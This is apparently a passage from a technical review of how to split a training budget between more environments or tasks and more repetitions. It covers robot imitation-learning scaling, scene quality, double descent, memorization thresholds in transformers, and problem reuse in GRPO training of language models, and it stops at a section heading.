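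Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, varied the number of places and the number of demonstrations in each. They used hand-held grippers to record 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, and about 107 per place were usable. One task was to pour from a bottle into a mug, and the other was to pick up a computer mouse and set it on its pad. They trained policies on 1 to 32 places and on different fractions of the demonstrations, then tested each one on a real robot in eight new places. The testers scored each stage of the task without knowing which policy they were watching.

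Their raw scores include results for four ways of dividing about 430 demonstrations. In the table, 1 is a perfect score. In the "same object" columns, every place used the same bottle or mouse. In the "new objects" columns, each training place had its own object, and the tests used unfamiliar objects as well.

| Places | Demonstrations per place | Pouring, same object | Mouse, same object | Pouring, new objects | Mouse, new objects |
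|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 27 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Using more places raised the score in every column, but by very different amounts. For the mouse task with one familiar mouse, spreading the demonstrations over eight times as many places raised the score by only 0.05, which is too small to be meaningful with 40 trials per policy. With unfamiliar mice, the same change more than doubled the score. Lin and colleagues set the length of training by the total number of demonstrations, so the policies in the four rows also received about the same amount of computation.

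When they kept the places fixed and added demonstrations, performance rose quickly, then levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per place. This resembles the constant amount per task in the survey formula and in the model of Cioba and colleagues.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend 50 demonstrations in each place, the point where more stop helping. But if the total number of demonstrations were the only limit, it would be better to collect fewer than 50 in each place and visit more places. In the table, 32 places with about 14 demonstrations each beat 8 places with about 55 in all four columns. Fifty makes sense when reaching a new place takes as much effort as collecting many demonstrations, as it may when a team has to move between buildings.

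The robot generalized more easily to new objects than to new rooms. After training with 8 objects in a single room, it scored about 0.8 on new objects in both tasks, but after training in 8 rooms it scored only about 0.6 to 0.7 in new rooms. Using several objects in each room helped when there were few rooms and made almost no difference with 16. Lin and colleagues tested the recommended setup, 32 places with one object and 50 demonstrations each, on two further tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon, and the robot then folded towels in 87.5% of trials and unplugged chargers in 90%, all in new places.

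They also fitted power laws, in which each doubling of the number of places removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors. For the mouse task, the fitted curve implies that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own mouse. Each fit uses only six points, from at most 32 places, so that figure is a long extrapolation, which they left for others to test.

All of these results depended on a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. Without this pretraining, the same network's pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Thirty-two rooms provided enough data to adapt a pretrained network to a task, but far too little to train one from scratch.

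### Later robot results

Other robotics groups have built on this relationship. *RoboPocket* (2026) uses it to check a new method of collecting data by phone, with 32 places and 47 object pairs. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) extends the framework to robots that receive a box drawn around the object they should handle.

*π0.5* (2025) provides a more demanding test. It describes a model that controls a mobile robot using camera images and instructions in everyday language. Its developers trained versions on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They adjusted the length of training so that every version was trained on the same number of distinct samples, which makes this a fixed-budget comparison. They then tested the robots on putting dishes in sinks, packing drawers, putting away laundry and making beds in mock homes that were not in the training data. Average performance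 generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, it roughly matched that of a model whose training data included the test homes.

That last result suggests that about a hundred homes can be enough if the model also trains on a lot of other data. This model had also learned from many other robots, laboratory recordings and material on the web. Without this additional data, a version trained on the same 104 locations did much worse, and so did one trained directly on the test homes. The household data was expensive to collect and made up only a small part of the training data.

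Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, kept the amount of data fixed and changed the kind of variety in it. They drew three subsets from a collection of over a million demonstrations, each a tenth of the total. One covered only a tenth of the scenes, one covered the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the final tests, and one took a tenth of the demonstrations from every task. They trained a model on each subset, then gave all the models the same additional training on four test tasks, such as folding shorts and making a sandwich. The average scores were 0.33 with few scenes, 0.36 with few tasks and 0.46 with the full variety. A model given only the additional training scored 0.28.

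The subset with full variety gave the best results, even though only 59% of its recordings contained the skills in the tests, compared with 71% for the subset of relevant tasks. In familiar settings, training on few scenes and training on few tasks gave about equally poor results. Having few scenes hurt performance more when the tests included distracting objects, or new objects and surroundings. This agrees with Lin and colleagues that training in many places helps, and it also shows that skills which look irrelevant can be worth including.

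But Shi and colleagues also found that one kind of variety is harmful. Different people perform the same movement at different speeds, so the training data pairs nearly identical situations with different actions. When they adjusted the recordings to remove these differences in speed, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, as much as they gained from using two and a half times as much data. The demonstrators' speeds varied for reasons unrelated to the task, so the network could learn nothing useful from the differences.

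The clearest counterexample is *MolmoB0T* (2026), in which a team at the research institute Ai2 generated demonstrations automatically in simulated houses and used them to train robots to pick up objects. With the total fixed at 50,000 demonstrations, increasing the number of houses had little effect in simulation or on a real robot. With the number of houses fixed at 5,000, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 steadily improved performance. This appears to reverse the result of Lin and colleagues.

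The two experiments cover very different parts of the curve. In the simulated houses, 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations over 5,000 houses is an average of only 2 to 10 per house, far below the 50 at which Lin and colleagues saw the benefit run out, so it is not surprising that more demonstrations helped. Each simulated house also has several rooms, so even a small set of houses contained many different backgrounds, and the team notes that it may need to test smaller sets to find the trend. The robot only had to pick things up, and its vision system had already learned from much other data. The 2026 result is good evidence that the benefit of new places runs out for a simple task, but it does not contradict the finding that 32 rooms are much better than 4.

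### A hundred good scenes or ten thousand cheap ones

Once a program can furnish houses, it is easy to make many scenes and harder to make good ones. In *Habitat Synthetic Scenes Dataset (HSSD-200)*, Khanna, Mao and colleagues (2023) compared the quantity and quality of scenes directly, using reinforcement learning. A simulated robot starts at a random spot in a house and has to find an object such as a bed, a sofa or a toilet. One group of agents trained in 122 houses that people had designed, mostly as copies of real homes. Another trained in 10,000 houses that a program called ProcTHOR had laid out and furnished. The researchers then tested both groups in 3D scans of real buildings without further training.

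| Training scenes | Success in the first set of real scans | Success in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 122 generated houses | 9.3% | 5.5% |
| 10,000 generated houses | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 122 human-designed houses | 19.2% | 14.4% |

Using 82 times as many generated houses added about three points, while replacing 122 generated houses with 122 human-designed ones added nine or ten. Khanna and colleagues conclude that adding more houses soon stops helping and that a lack of realism then limits performance.

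"Realism" covers several things here. The human-designed collection contains 18,656 different objects, and the generated one contains 1,547. Human-designed houses hold about 330 objects on average, compared with 75 in generated houses, and their furniture is arranged more like that of real homes. The 122 human-designed houses were therefore more varied than the 10,000 generated ones in some of the ways that matter for finding a sofa. Tobin and colleagues similarly found that thousands of additional pictures added little without new textures. The comparison cannot separate the effect of lifelike scenes from the effect of having twelve times as many objects.

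The advantage of human-designed houses also depended on where the agents were tested. In generated houses, agents trained in the 10,000 generated houses succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 10% for agents trained in human-designed houses. Training in human-designed houses made agents better in places that resemble them, including real houses. This advantage disappeared when Khanna and colleagues trained both groups further on 145 of the real scans. Both then succeeded about 48% of the time, as did an agent trained only on those scans. Better synthetic scenes are thus worth obtaining mainly when scenes from the place of use are unavailable.

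Khanna and colleagues trained every agent until it stopped improving, however many steps that took, so they didn't compare the collections at a fixed budget either. Their result concerns the best that each collection can achieve, and a different collection could be better for someone with less computation.

Since then, generated scenes have become more numerous and more useful, at least for training robots to handle objects. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) offers 232,000 scenes, and models that do better at picking up objects in its simulated tests also tend to do better on real robots. Robots trained entirely on *MolmoB0T*'s simulated demonstrations succeeded in 79% of real pick-and-place trials, more than twice the rate of the best comparison model, which had learned from real demonstrations. But *MolmoB0T* found little benefit from adding houses when the number of demonstrations was fixed. Its success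 seems to come more from the number of demonstrations and the variety of objects and grips, which is compatible with what Khanna and colleagues found.

### What a sweep at one budget leaves out

These experiments isolate the number of instances well, especially in games, where everything else can stay the same, but nearly all of them stay within one set of rules. Procgen contains 16 games, but each agent plays only one, so the results do not show whether it is better to train for 200 million steps on one game or to divide those steps among all 16. Zhang and colleagues argue that new instances under old rules cannot substitute for new environments if the aim is a general agent. Even within one game, adding levels may not vary everything that matters. For example, every CoinRun level has the coin at the far right, and a later section describes what agents learned from that.

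The other gap is that most of the sweeps vary the number of instances at only one total budget, such as 200 million steps. *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* warns that larger sets of levels usually take more interaction to learn, so a very small budget might favour a smaller set. The game experiments cannot show at what budget this would happen, because their budgets were large enough for the biggest sets to do well.

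The robot study by Lin and colleagues is an exception because it varied both the number of places and the number of demonstrations. It shows that the number of demonstrations a new place is worth can change a lot. In the pouring task with one bottle, 4 places and about 107 demonstrations in total gave a score of 0.28. Another 107 demonstrations in the same 4 places raised it to 0.48, while spreading the original 107 over 8 places raised it to 0.44. By this rough calculation, each new place was worth about 20 demonstrations, although Lin and colleagues consider results from so few demonstrations unreliable. With 8 places and 428 demonstrations, the score was 0.73. Doubling the demonstrations in those 8 places did not improve the score, which was 0.69, but spreading the doubled total over 16 places raised it to 0.87.

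## Memorization thresholds and double descent

In the game experiments, more training levels almost always meant better scores on new levels. Some learning curves instead show *double descent*, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. If the number of training levels had this effect, a designer who compared 100 levels with 1,000 might conclude that extra levels do harm, and stop just before they start to help. Small transformers show a different effect, in which the same amount of extra training improves performance on new tasks or ruins it, depending on how many tasks are in the training set.

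### How test error can fall twice

Suppose a program fits a curve to ten noisy measurements by adjusting the curve's coefficients. With three coefficients, the curve cannot pass through every point, so it follows the general trend and much of the noise averages out. With ten, exactly one curve passes through all ten points, and it usually swings wildly between them, so it predicts new points poorly. With a thousand, infinitely many curves fit perfectly, but common training methods tend to find one with small coefficients, which usually swings less, so test error falls again. Test error peaks near the *interpolation threshold*, where the model can only just fit its training data.

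Double descent is best known as an effect of growing the model while the data stay fixed, but it can also occur when the model stays fixed and the amount of data grows. A model with 100 coefficients has many perfect fits to 30 examples, one to 100 examples and usually none to 1,000, so going from 30 examples to 100 can raise its test error. Training time can have a similar effect. A large network tends to learn broad patterns first and then fit the noise, which raises test error, but with much more training the error sometimes falls again.

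The versions of double descent with growing data and growing training time matter most for dividing a budget, because adding instances resembles adding data, and practising longer on the same instances resembles training for longer. All three versions concern error on unseen cases, so training performance alone cannot show that any of them has occurred.

### Value estimates that get worse and then better

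The clearest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features*. Their agent follows a fixed policy and only learns the *value* of each state, which is the total future reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. A good set of estimates is consistent from one state to the next. The *Bellman error* measures the inconsistency as the average over states of

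(expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state − value of this state)²,

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count.

The model is a network with one hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random and fixed, so training only fits the N output weights, using a form of least squares. The problem is then simple enough for Brellmann and colleagues to derive formulas for the error when N and the number of distinct visited states, m, are both large. The error over all states peaks where N equals m.

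They checked this on a simulated taxi with 356 states. The data contained 5,000 transitions between states but only 310 different states, and the error peaked at about 310 parameters, not 5,000. Revisiting a state therefore adds data without moving the threshold. Training error, measured on the recorded transitions, was already close to its minimum at 310 parameters and stayed flat afterwards, so an experimenter who looked only at training error would have missed the peak.

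Penalizing large weights removed the peak, and so did visiting more states. In an artificial environment with 500 states, the peak shrank as coverage rose from 86% to 99.8%, and it disappeared when the data covered every state. This is partly true by definition, since an agent that has visited every state has no unseen states left to fail on. Changing the discount factor from 0 to 0.99 made little difference. At 0 the model only has to predict the next reward, which is ordinary supervised learning, so the peak looks like the double descent known from supervised learning carried over into reinforcement learning.

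Brellmann and colleagues varied model size, not the number of levels, and their agent never changed its behaviour. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value estimate of this general kind, so the peak could matter in practice. But a worse value estimate doesn't always produce a worse policy, and an agent that is still learning also changes which states it visits.

### A double descent without a test set

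In a short preliminary paper, *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (November 2025), Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli studied agents that do learn to act. They trained agents on Frozen-Lake, a small grid game about crossing ice without falling into holes. They compared five network sizes, from one layer of 64 units to three layers of 128, with fifteen runs each.

They measured *policy entropy*, which is how random the agent's choices are. It is 0 if the agent always picks the same action in a given state, and about 1.39 if it picks among four actions with equal probability. They chose it because the usual training loss can rise while an agent improves, for example when the agent reaches states it has not seen before.

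In the smaller networks, entropy fell to nearly zero within 2,000 episodes. In the largest network, it stayed high for much longer. In a network with three layers of 64 units, entropy fell, rose around episode 3,500 and then fell again. Veselý and colleagues interpret these curves as double descent over training time, and suggest that large networks end up with simpler policies that generalize better.

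The experiment cannot support that conclusion because it had no held-out test. Entropy doesn't measure whether the agent's choices are good, and an agent can become completely certain of a bad route. A temporary rise in entropy could also mean that the agent was unlearning a mistake. The paper acknowledges the need to check whether the pattern accompanies better generalization, and proposes doing so in procedurally generated games. It gives a reason to look for double descent in agents that learn to act, but does not demonstrate it.

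### The dip in the game curves

The curve for CoinRun-Platforms, the harder version of CoinRun, looks more promising because scores dipped at 1,600 training levels and then recovered. Cobbe and colleagues found a similar late rise in many Procgen games.

But this curve resembles double descent only in its shape. It shows scores on the training levels, and the scores on new levels never dipped. At the peak of a double descent, a model fits its training data almost perfectly and fails on new cases, whereas the agent trained on 1,600 levels did comparatively badly on those same levels.

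A simpler explanation is that 1,600 levels may have been too many to memorize and too few to teach general skills. With 100 levels, the agent trained for 20 million steps on each, which may be enough to memorize them. With 1,600, it trained for only 1.25 million steps on each. With unlimited levels, the agent could succeed only by learning general skills, and the easy levels among them provided an implicit curriculum.

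Researchers could test whether the dip and double descent share a cause by varying the number of levels, network size and training length together, and scoring every agent on both old and new levels. If the dip marks an interpolation threshold, larger networks should move it to a larger number of levels, stronger penalties on large weights should shrink it, and the score on new levels should also dip at a nearby number of levels. If the cause is too little time to memorize, longer training should move the dip even when the network stays the same size.

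The implicit curriculum needs a separate test, because easy levels mainly help the agent discover rewards. The researchers could train a second set of networks to imitate an expert on the same levels, which would remove the need for discovery. If the late rise in training performance disappeared, discovery would be the likely cause. Removing the easy levels from the large training sets would test the curriculum with fewer resources.

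### Memorizing tasks or learning the method

Experiments with small transformers can show what a model has learned on each side of such a change. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers on regression tasks whose best solutions have exact formulas. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights, w. An input x is a list of eight random numbers, and its answer y is the weighted sum w·x plus noise. The model reads a sequence of up to 16 inputs with their answers, and predicts each answer from its input and the earlier pairs. This is *in-context learning*, in which the model has to work out the task from the examples it reads, without changing its parameters.

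Training used a fixed set of M tasks, but every sequence had new inputs and new noise. A task therefore corresponds to an instance, and a sequence to a rollout on it. The total was fixed at 128 million sequences, so increasing M left fewer sequences for each task.

There are two good ways to solve this problem. The *memorizing predictor* knows the M training tasks and works out which of them could have produced the examples so far. It gives task i a weight proportional to

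exp(−E_i / 2σ²),

where E_i is the sum of squared errors that task i would make on those examples and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. If one task has a total squared error of 1 and another has 3, the first gets about 55 times the weight. The prediction uses the weighted average of the tasks. On a new task, the memorizing predictor can only offer a blend of old ones.

The *general predictor* ignores the list and estimates the weights directly from the examples, using a standard method called ridge regression:

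ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

Here X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains their answers and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate slightly towards zero, which keeps a few noisy examples from producing extreme weights. This method is the best possible when any list of weights could come up.

The memorizing predictor always has the lowest achievable error on the training tasks. Training therefore favors memorization no matter how large M is, and a model that fully minimized its training loss would never generalize.

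With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the general predictor, and its error on new tasks fell. Raventós and colleagues then trained on two and four times as many sequences without adding tasks. This pushed models towards memorization only below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, although the researchers had expected it to do so for every model.

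| Training tasks | Sequences per task in the original budget | Effect of more sequences from the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Further from the general predictor |
| 16,384 | about 7,800 | Further from the general predictor |
| 32,768 | about 3,900 | Closer to the general predictor |
| 1,048,576 | about 120 | Closer to the general predictor |

With the original budget, the change from memorizing to generalizing was gradual. Extra training increased the difference between models on either side of the threshold, making the change sharper. Raventós and colleagues expect it to become sudden if the number of sequences per task grows without limit.

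The transformer beat the memorizing predictor even after that predictor was blurred by the amount that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the transformer was not merely memorizing the training tasks imprecisely because there were too many to tell apart.

The threshold also grew only roughly linearly with the problem's complexity, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 weights to 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so a model that had to cover that space with examples would have needed far more.

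A larger model does not always need fewer training tasks. A smaller transformer switched at a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that model deeper or wider raised the threshold. In CoinRun, by contrast, the deeper network needed far fewer levels than the small one, possibly because a game network first has to learn to see and move, which is hard for a small network. In the regression task, extra capacity may mainly give the model more room to memorize.

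At the original budget, error on new tasks fell as the number of tasks grew, without a peak in the middle. Over training time, models below the threshold got closer to the general predictor and then moved away without returning, so neither pattern is double descent.

### A race between two solutions

A network can generalize even when memorizing would give lower training error. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, argue that in their model this happens because the network runs out of time to memorize, not because it lacks the capacity.

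A transformer learns labels for K random items. Each training sequence contains 100 labelled items, followed by one of those items without its label. The transformer can memorize the label of every item, or find the matching item earlier in the sequence and copy its label. Only copying works for new items. The transformer memorized when K was well below about 10,000 and learned to copy when K was well above it.

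Nguyen and Reddy measured how long the memorizing part of the network takes to learn its labels when trained alone. It could memorize all the sets they tried, from 500 to 50,000 items, so capacity was not the limit. The time needed grew roughly as K^0.7. The time needed to learn copying did not depend on K, but it grew in proportion to N, the number of labelled items in a sequence. If memorization finishes first, almost no error remains to drive the learning of copying, and the network never learns it. The threshold K* is where the two times are equal:

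K*^0.7 ∝ N, so K* ∝ N^(1/0.7) ≈ N^1.43.

In the experiments, the exponent was 1.41, so doubling the sequence length multiplies the number of items needed by about 2.7. A successful prediction of this kind is much better evidence for the race than the existence of a threshold, which a shortage of capacity could also explain.

Near the threshold, small differences in the random starting weights decide the outcome of the race. With K at 9,666, some runs learned copying fairly early and others never did, with few in between. An average over such runs would describe a moderately general network, although hardly any of the runs produced one. A designer who trains only once near a threshold could reach the wrong conclusion about the number of tasks.

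### Generalization that fades

A network that learns to generalize before it memorizes may not keep generalizing. Once Nguyen and Reddy's network has learned to copy, little error remains and memorization slows greatly but continues. If training applies a stronger penalty to the weights used for copying, those weights shrink as memorization makes them unnecessary, and accuracy on new items falls back to chance. Researchers call this *transient generalization*.

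Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found transient generalization in three kinds of task: linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a series of draws. They describe the transformer's output as a weighted average of the memorizing and general predictors. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

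c × N^(1−α) × A(D) − C(D).

A(D) is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training error. C(D) is a penalty for its greater complexity, estimated from how small ordinary file-compression programs can make each predictor's code and data. The constants c and α, and a third inside C, come from fitting the formula to trained models. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the model generalizes. As N grows, the advantage in training error can outweigh the penalty. With only three fitted constants, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs with an average R² of 0.97 in linear regression.

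Setting the expression to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

N* = [C(D) / (c × A(D))]^(1/(1−α)).

More tasks delay this moment in two ways. A longer list of tasks is more complex to store, so C rises. If the list covers the space densely, its predictions are also nearly the same as the general predictor's, so A shrinks. If α were 0.5, doubling C and halving A would multiply the time by 16. In the urn task, N* grew faster than linearly with the number of tasks, as the formula predicts, although the last two measured points departed from the predicted curve.

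This account conflicts with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, more training only brings the model closer to the general predictor. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw models trained on many tasks still drifting slowly towards memorization. The threshold may therefore partly reflect how long the researchers trained their models. Raventós and colleagues did train a smaller model for four times as long and found the same threshold, but no finite run can rule out a drift that begins later.

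Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) reconcile much of this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by finding evidence for two thresholds. Their tasks are ten-state *Markov chains*, processes in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A memorizing network identifies which of the K training chains produced a sequence and recalls that chain's probabilities. A general network estimates the probabilities by counting how often each state has followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

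With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorized without ever learning the counting method, while with more it learned to count first. To test whether the relative speed of memorization and learning to count sets this lower threshold, Gibson and colleagues changed each speed. Slowing the learning of the counting method roughly doubled the threshold, even though the network's architecture, and therefore its capacity, stayed the same. Speeding up memorization, by giving part of the network the identity of the chain it was reading, raised the threshold tenfold.

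With between 94 and about 7,000 chains, the network learned to count and then gradually went back to memorizing. The time before it went back grew approximately as (7,000 − K)^(−2), where K is the number of chains, so halving the distance to 7,000 made generalization last about four times as long. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect generalization to last indefinitely because the network cannot store and retrieve so many chains. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that recalls the probabilities lowered the corresponding threshold tenfold, which suggests a capacity limit.

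The lower threshold is well supported, but the upper one is an extrapolation, because no experiment can run forever to confirm that a network keeps generalizing. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains that the network memorizes, put the limit nearer 5,000. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues also allows the time to memorization to become practically infinite without a hard limit on capacity. For a designer with an ordinary budget, it may not matter whether the network never memorizes or does so only after a thousand times more training.

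### Tasks that cover only part of the space

In the experiments so far, the training tasks came from the same broad distribution as the test tasks, but a designer often has thousands of tasks from only a narrow part of that distribution. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, studied the range of tasks separately from their number. Each task was again a list of weights, this time ten, treated as an arrow of fixed length. They trained transformers only on arrows within a certain angle of a central direction, and drew a new arrow for each sequence so that the number of tasks was unlimited.

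At angles below about 120°, the transformer worked well inside the training range and failed outside it. From about 120° upwards, it worked for every direction, including the one opposite the centre. With noisy answers, the threshold was about 135°. Below the threshold, more tasks from the same range would not have produced a fully general solution, because the supply of tasks was already unlimited.

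The transformers extended what they had learned to a large region with no training tasks, but only after training on most of the space. In ten dimensions, the change came when the training tasks covered directions within about 120° of the centre, which make up about 94% of all directions. The change came at about the same angle in three dimensions, though, where those directions make up only 75%.

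A further 480 models combined twelve angles with ten task counts, from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range solved new tasks only within that range. Solving new tasks everywhere required both many training tasks and a wide range. With few tasks, a wider range could even hurt performance on new tasks inside it, probably because the training tasks were spread too thinly. These results fit Du and colleagues' theory, which requires training tasks to reach every relevant direction fairly evenly. An angle of 15° includes some variation in all ten directions, but very little in nine of them.

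### When repetition does harm

These experiments show that more training on the same tasks can worsen performance on new ones. This changes the exchange rate between tasks and rollouts, which was calculated on the assumption that another rollout on old instances always has some value, even if a shrinking one. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues got worse at new tasks when trained on further sequences from 1,024 tasks, but better when trained on further sequences from 32,768. In the first case, a designer who cannot add new tasks should stop training and save the rest of the budget.

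How much repetition is safe also depends on the number of tasks, but two studies found opposite trends. In the smaller model of Raventós and colleagues, the training time that brought the model closest to the general predictor grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, for up to 1,024 tasks. Four times as many tasks allowed only about twice as much training, so the best number of sequences per task fell by about half. In the urn task of Wurgaft and colleagues, the time until memorization took over grew faster than the number of tasks, so the model could practice each task more before that happened. Both results may be right, because the first concerns when generalization starts to decline and the second concerns when memorization overtakes it.

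The thresholds will not transfer to other settings. They range from 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression problems, and they depend on the network, the input length and the penalties on the weights. A designer can instead save copies of the model during training and test them on held-out instances. If the score on the training instances keeps rising while the score on new ones falls, further training on the same instances is doing harm. Keshari's result for the Procgen heist game is a milder case, in which longer training helped only on the training levels.

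In the closest comparison for agents, *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to imitate experts in MiniHack, a collection of dungeon games. They then gave the transformers unfamiliar games, with a few demonstrations in the input. Performance with one demonstration improved as the number of training games rose from one to eight, then levelled off. With a single training game, adding levels helped up to about 30,000.

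Raparthy and colleagues also found that the kind of repetition matters. They trained one model on recordings from a game that sometimes repeated the player's previous action at random, and another on recordings without this randomness. The first model did better on a new game, even when the new game had no randomness. Without randomness, several demonstrations of the same level are identical, and the model can succeed in training by copying them. Randomness makes each demonstration slightly different, so the model has to learn how to use one that does not quite match its own situation.

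## Language models: repeating problems or adding new ones

The small transformers in the last section started from random weights, so everything they knew came from their training tasks. A language model starts reinforcement learning after training on a huge amount of text, and it can often solve some of the practice problems before the first update. This affects how many times it can train on a problem before repetition does harm. In most of the experiments here, the environment is mathematics with a program that checks final answers, and each problem is an instance. Developers can collect more problems or have the model answer the old ones again.

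### From a group of answers to an update

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, as in the opening section's example with eight answers. Every word in an answer gets that answer's score, even in the false steps of an answer that ends correctly. GRPO also limits large changes to the model to keep training stable. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which takes less memory.

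If all the answers in a group are wrong, the model learns nothing, and the same is true if all of them are right. For a model that succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If a model has probability p of answering a problem correctly, the chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones is about 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.9 and 8% at p = 0.99. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) uses a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so the average size of a score is 2p(1 − p), which is largest when the model gets half its answers right.

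A problem therefore becomes less useful for training as the model masters it, even if the model memorizes nothing. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested leaving groups with identical rewards out of the update calculation and permanently retiring any problem the model had solved at least 90% of the time. Each change raised the level at which they estimated performance would plateau.

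### The same total from fewer problems

The most direct test of repetition fixes the total number of uses and varies how many problems share them. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran this test with Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, and a collection of more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They kept

unique problems × reuse factor = total uses

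constant. Suppose the total is 50,000 uses. A reuse factor of 1 requires 50,000 problems, a factor of 25 requires 2,000, and a factor of 100 requires only 500. For each run, Tan and colleagues drew a new random subset with the same mix of difficulties and cycled through it until they reached the total. They then measured *test loss*, the share of 500 held-out problems from the same collection that the model got wrong.

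Test loss did not get significantly worse up to a reuse factor of 25, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted. In the example, 2,000 problems would do about as well as 50,000, but 500 would be too few. Reuse starts to hurt somewhere between 25 and 100, and the exact point probably depends on the model and the total budget.

Tan and colleagues sorted the problems from easy to hard and repeated that order on every pass. A run with no repetition therefore goes from easy to hard once, while a run with a reuse factor of 25 does so 25 times and returns to easy problems late in training. If this difference in order helps or hurts training, it could hide a small effect of repetition.

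Tan and colleagues also fitted a formula for how test loss falls with the amount of training data:

log(test loss) = −k × log(data) + constant.

The slope k rises with model size but levels off. Based on the fitted values for base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions), doubling the data removes about 3.5% of errors for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 8% for a 72-billion-parameter model. Repeated problems worked about as well as new ones when each was used up to 25 times, so a team with a few thousand problems could get most of this improvement by reusing them.

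These results all concern mathematics. Training on the full collection also improved scores on other sets of mathematics problems, from school exercises to competition questions, but it barely changed scores on programming and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. Tan and colleagues measured transfer while increasing the amount of training, but did not report how it changed with the reuse factor. Their experiment supports repeating mathematics problems to improve at mathematics, but does not show how the missing 48,000 problems might have affected performance in other subjects.

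### How many answers per visit

The model can write a few answers to each problem or hundreds. Cheng and colleagues studied this choice with three base models and about 120,000 hours of computation on H200 processors. The total number of answers, or rollouts, is again problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates.

With a budget of 2^20 rollouts (about a million) and 32 problems per batch, sampling 8 rollouts per problem uses 256 rollouts per update and allows 4,096 updates. Sampling 512 rollouts per problem uses 16,384 per update and allows only 64 updates. More rollouts per problem make each update more precise but reduce the number of updates.

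Cheng and colleagues tried between 8 and 2,048 rollouts per problem. With fewer rollouts, the model improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, so the best number of rollouts rose with the budget, up to a point. On problems that the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, 512 rollouts remained the best choice at the largest budgets.

On problems that the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number of attempts per problem stopped rising sooner. Larger groups of attempts make a rare success more likely, but they also spend most of their attempts on problems that the model still never solves. With smaller groups, the budget allows more updates, and the model can build on the problems where it has begun to succeed.

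Extra rollouts also help in different ways on easy and hard problems. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems the model solved at least once in four attempts and the share it solved all four times. On the easier set, large groups of rollouts mainly increased the share solved all four times, making the model more reliable at what it could already do. On the harder set, they mainly increased the share solved at least once, allowing the model to solve problems it had previously missed.

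Larger groups help partly by reducing what Cheng and colleagues call interference, in which an update that improves the model on one problem can make it worse on another. Even on the easier set, the model ended training with almost no correct answers on some problems it had solved at least 30% of the time. With the same total computation, larger groups left fewer problems in this state, because each update used a better measurement of every problem in the batch.

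Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. They compared 4, 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem, and the best number rose with the budget. Khatri and colleagues, however, found almost no difference between 8 and 32. They kept the total batch size fixed, so more rollouts per problem meant fewer problems in each batch, and they tested a much narrower range than Cheng and colleagues. The number of rollouts per problem probably matters little within a factor of four and much more between 8 and 512.

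Changing the number of problems per batch moved the validation score less than changing the number of rollouts per problem. The effects were 1.9% and 9.2% respectively on the easier set, and 2.2% and 3.1% on the harder set. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the smallest number of problems per batch that keeps training stable. That minimum is higher for hard problems.

### The batch and the pool

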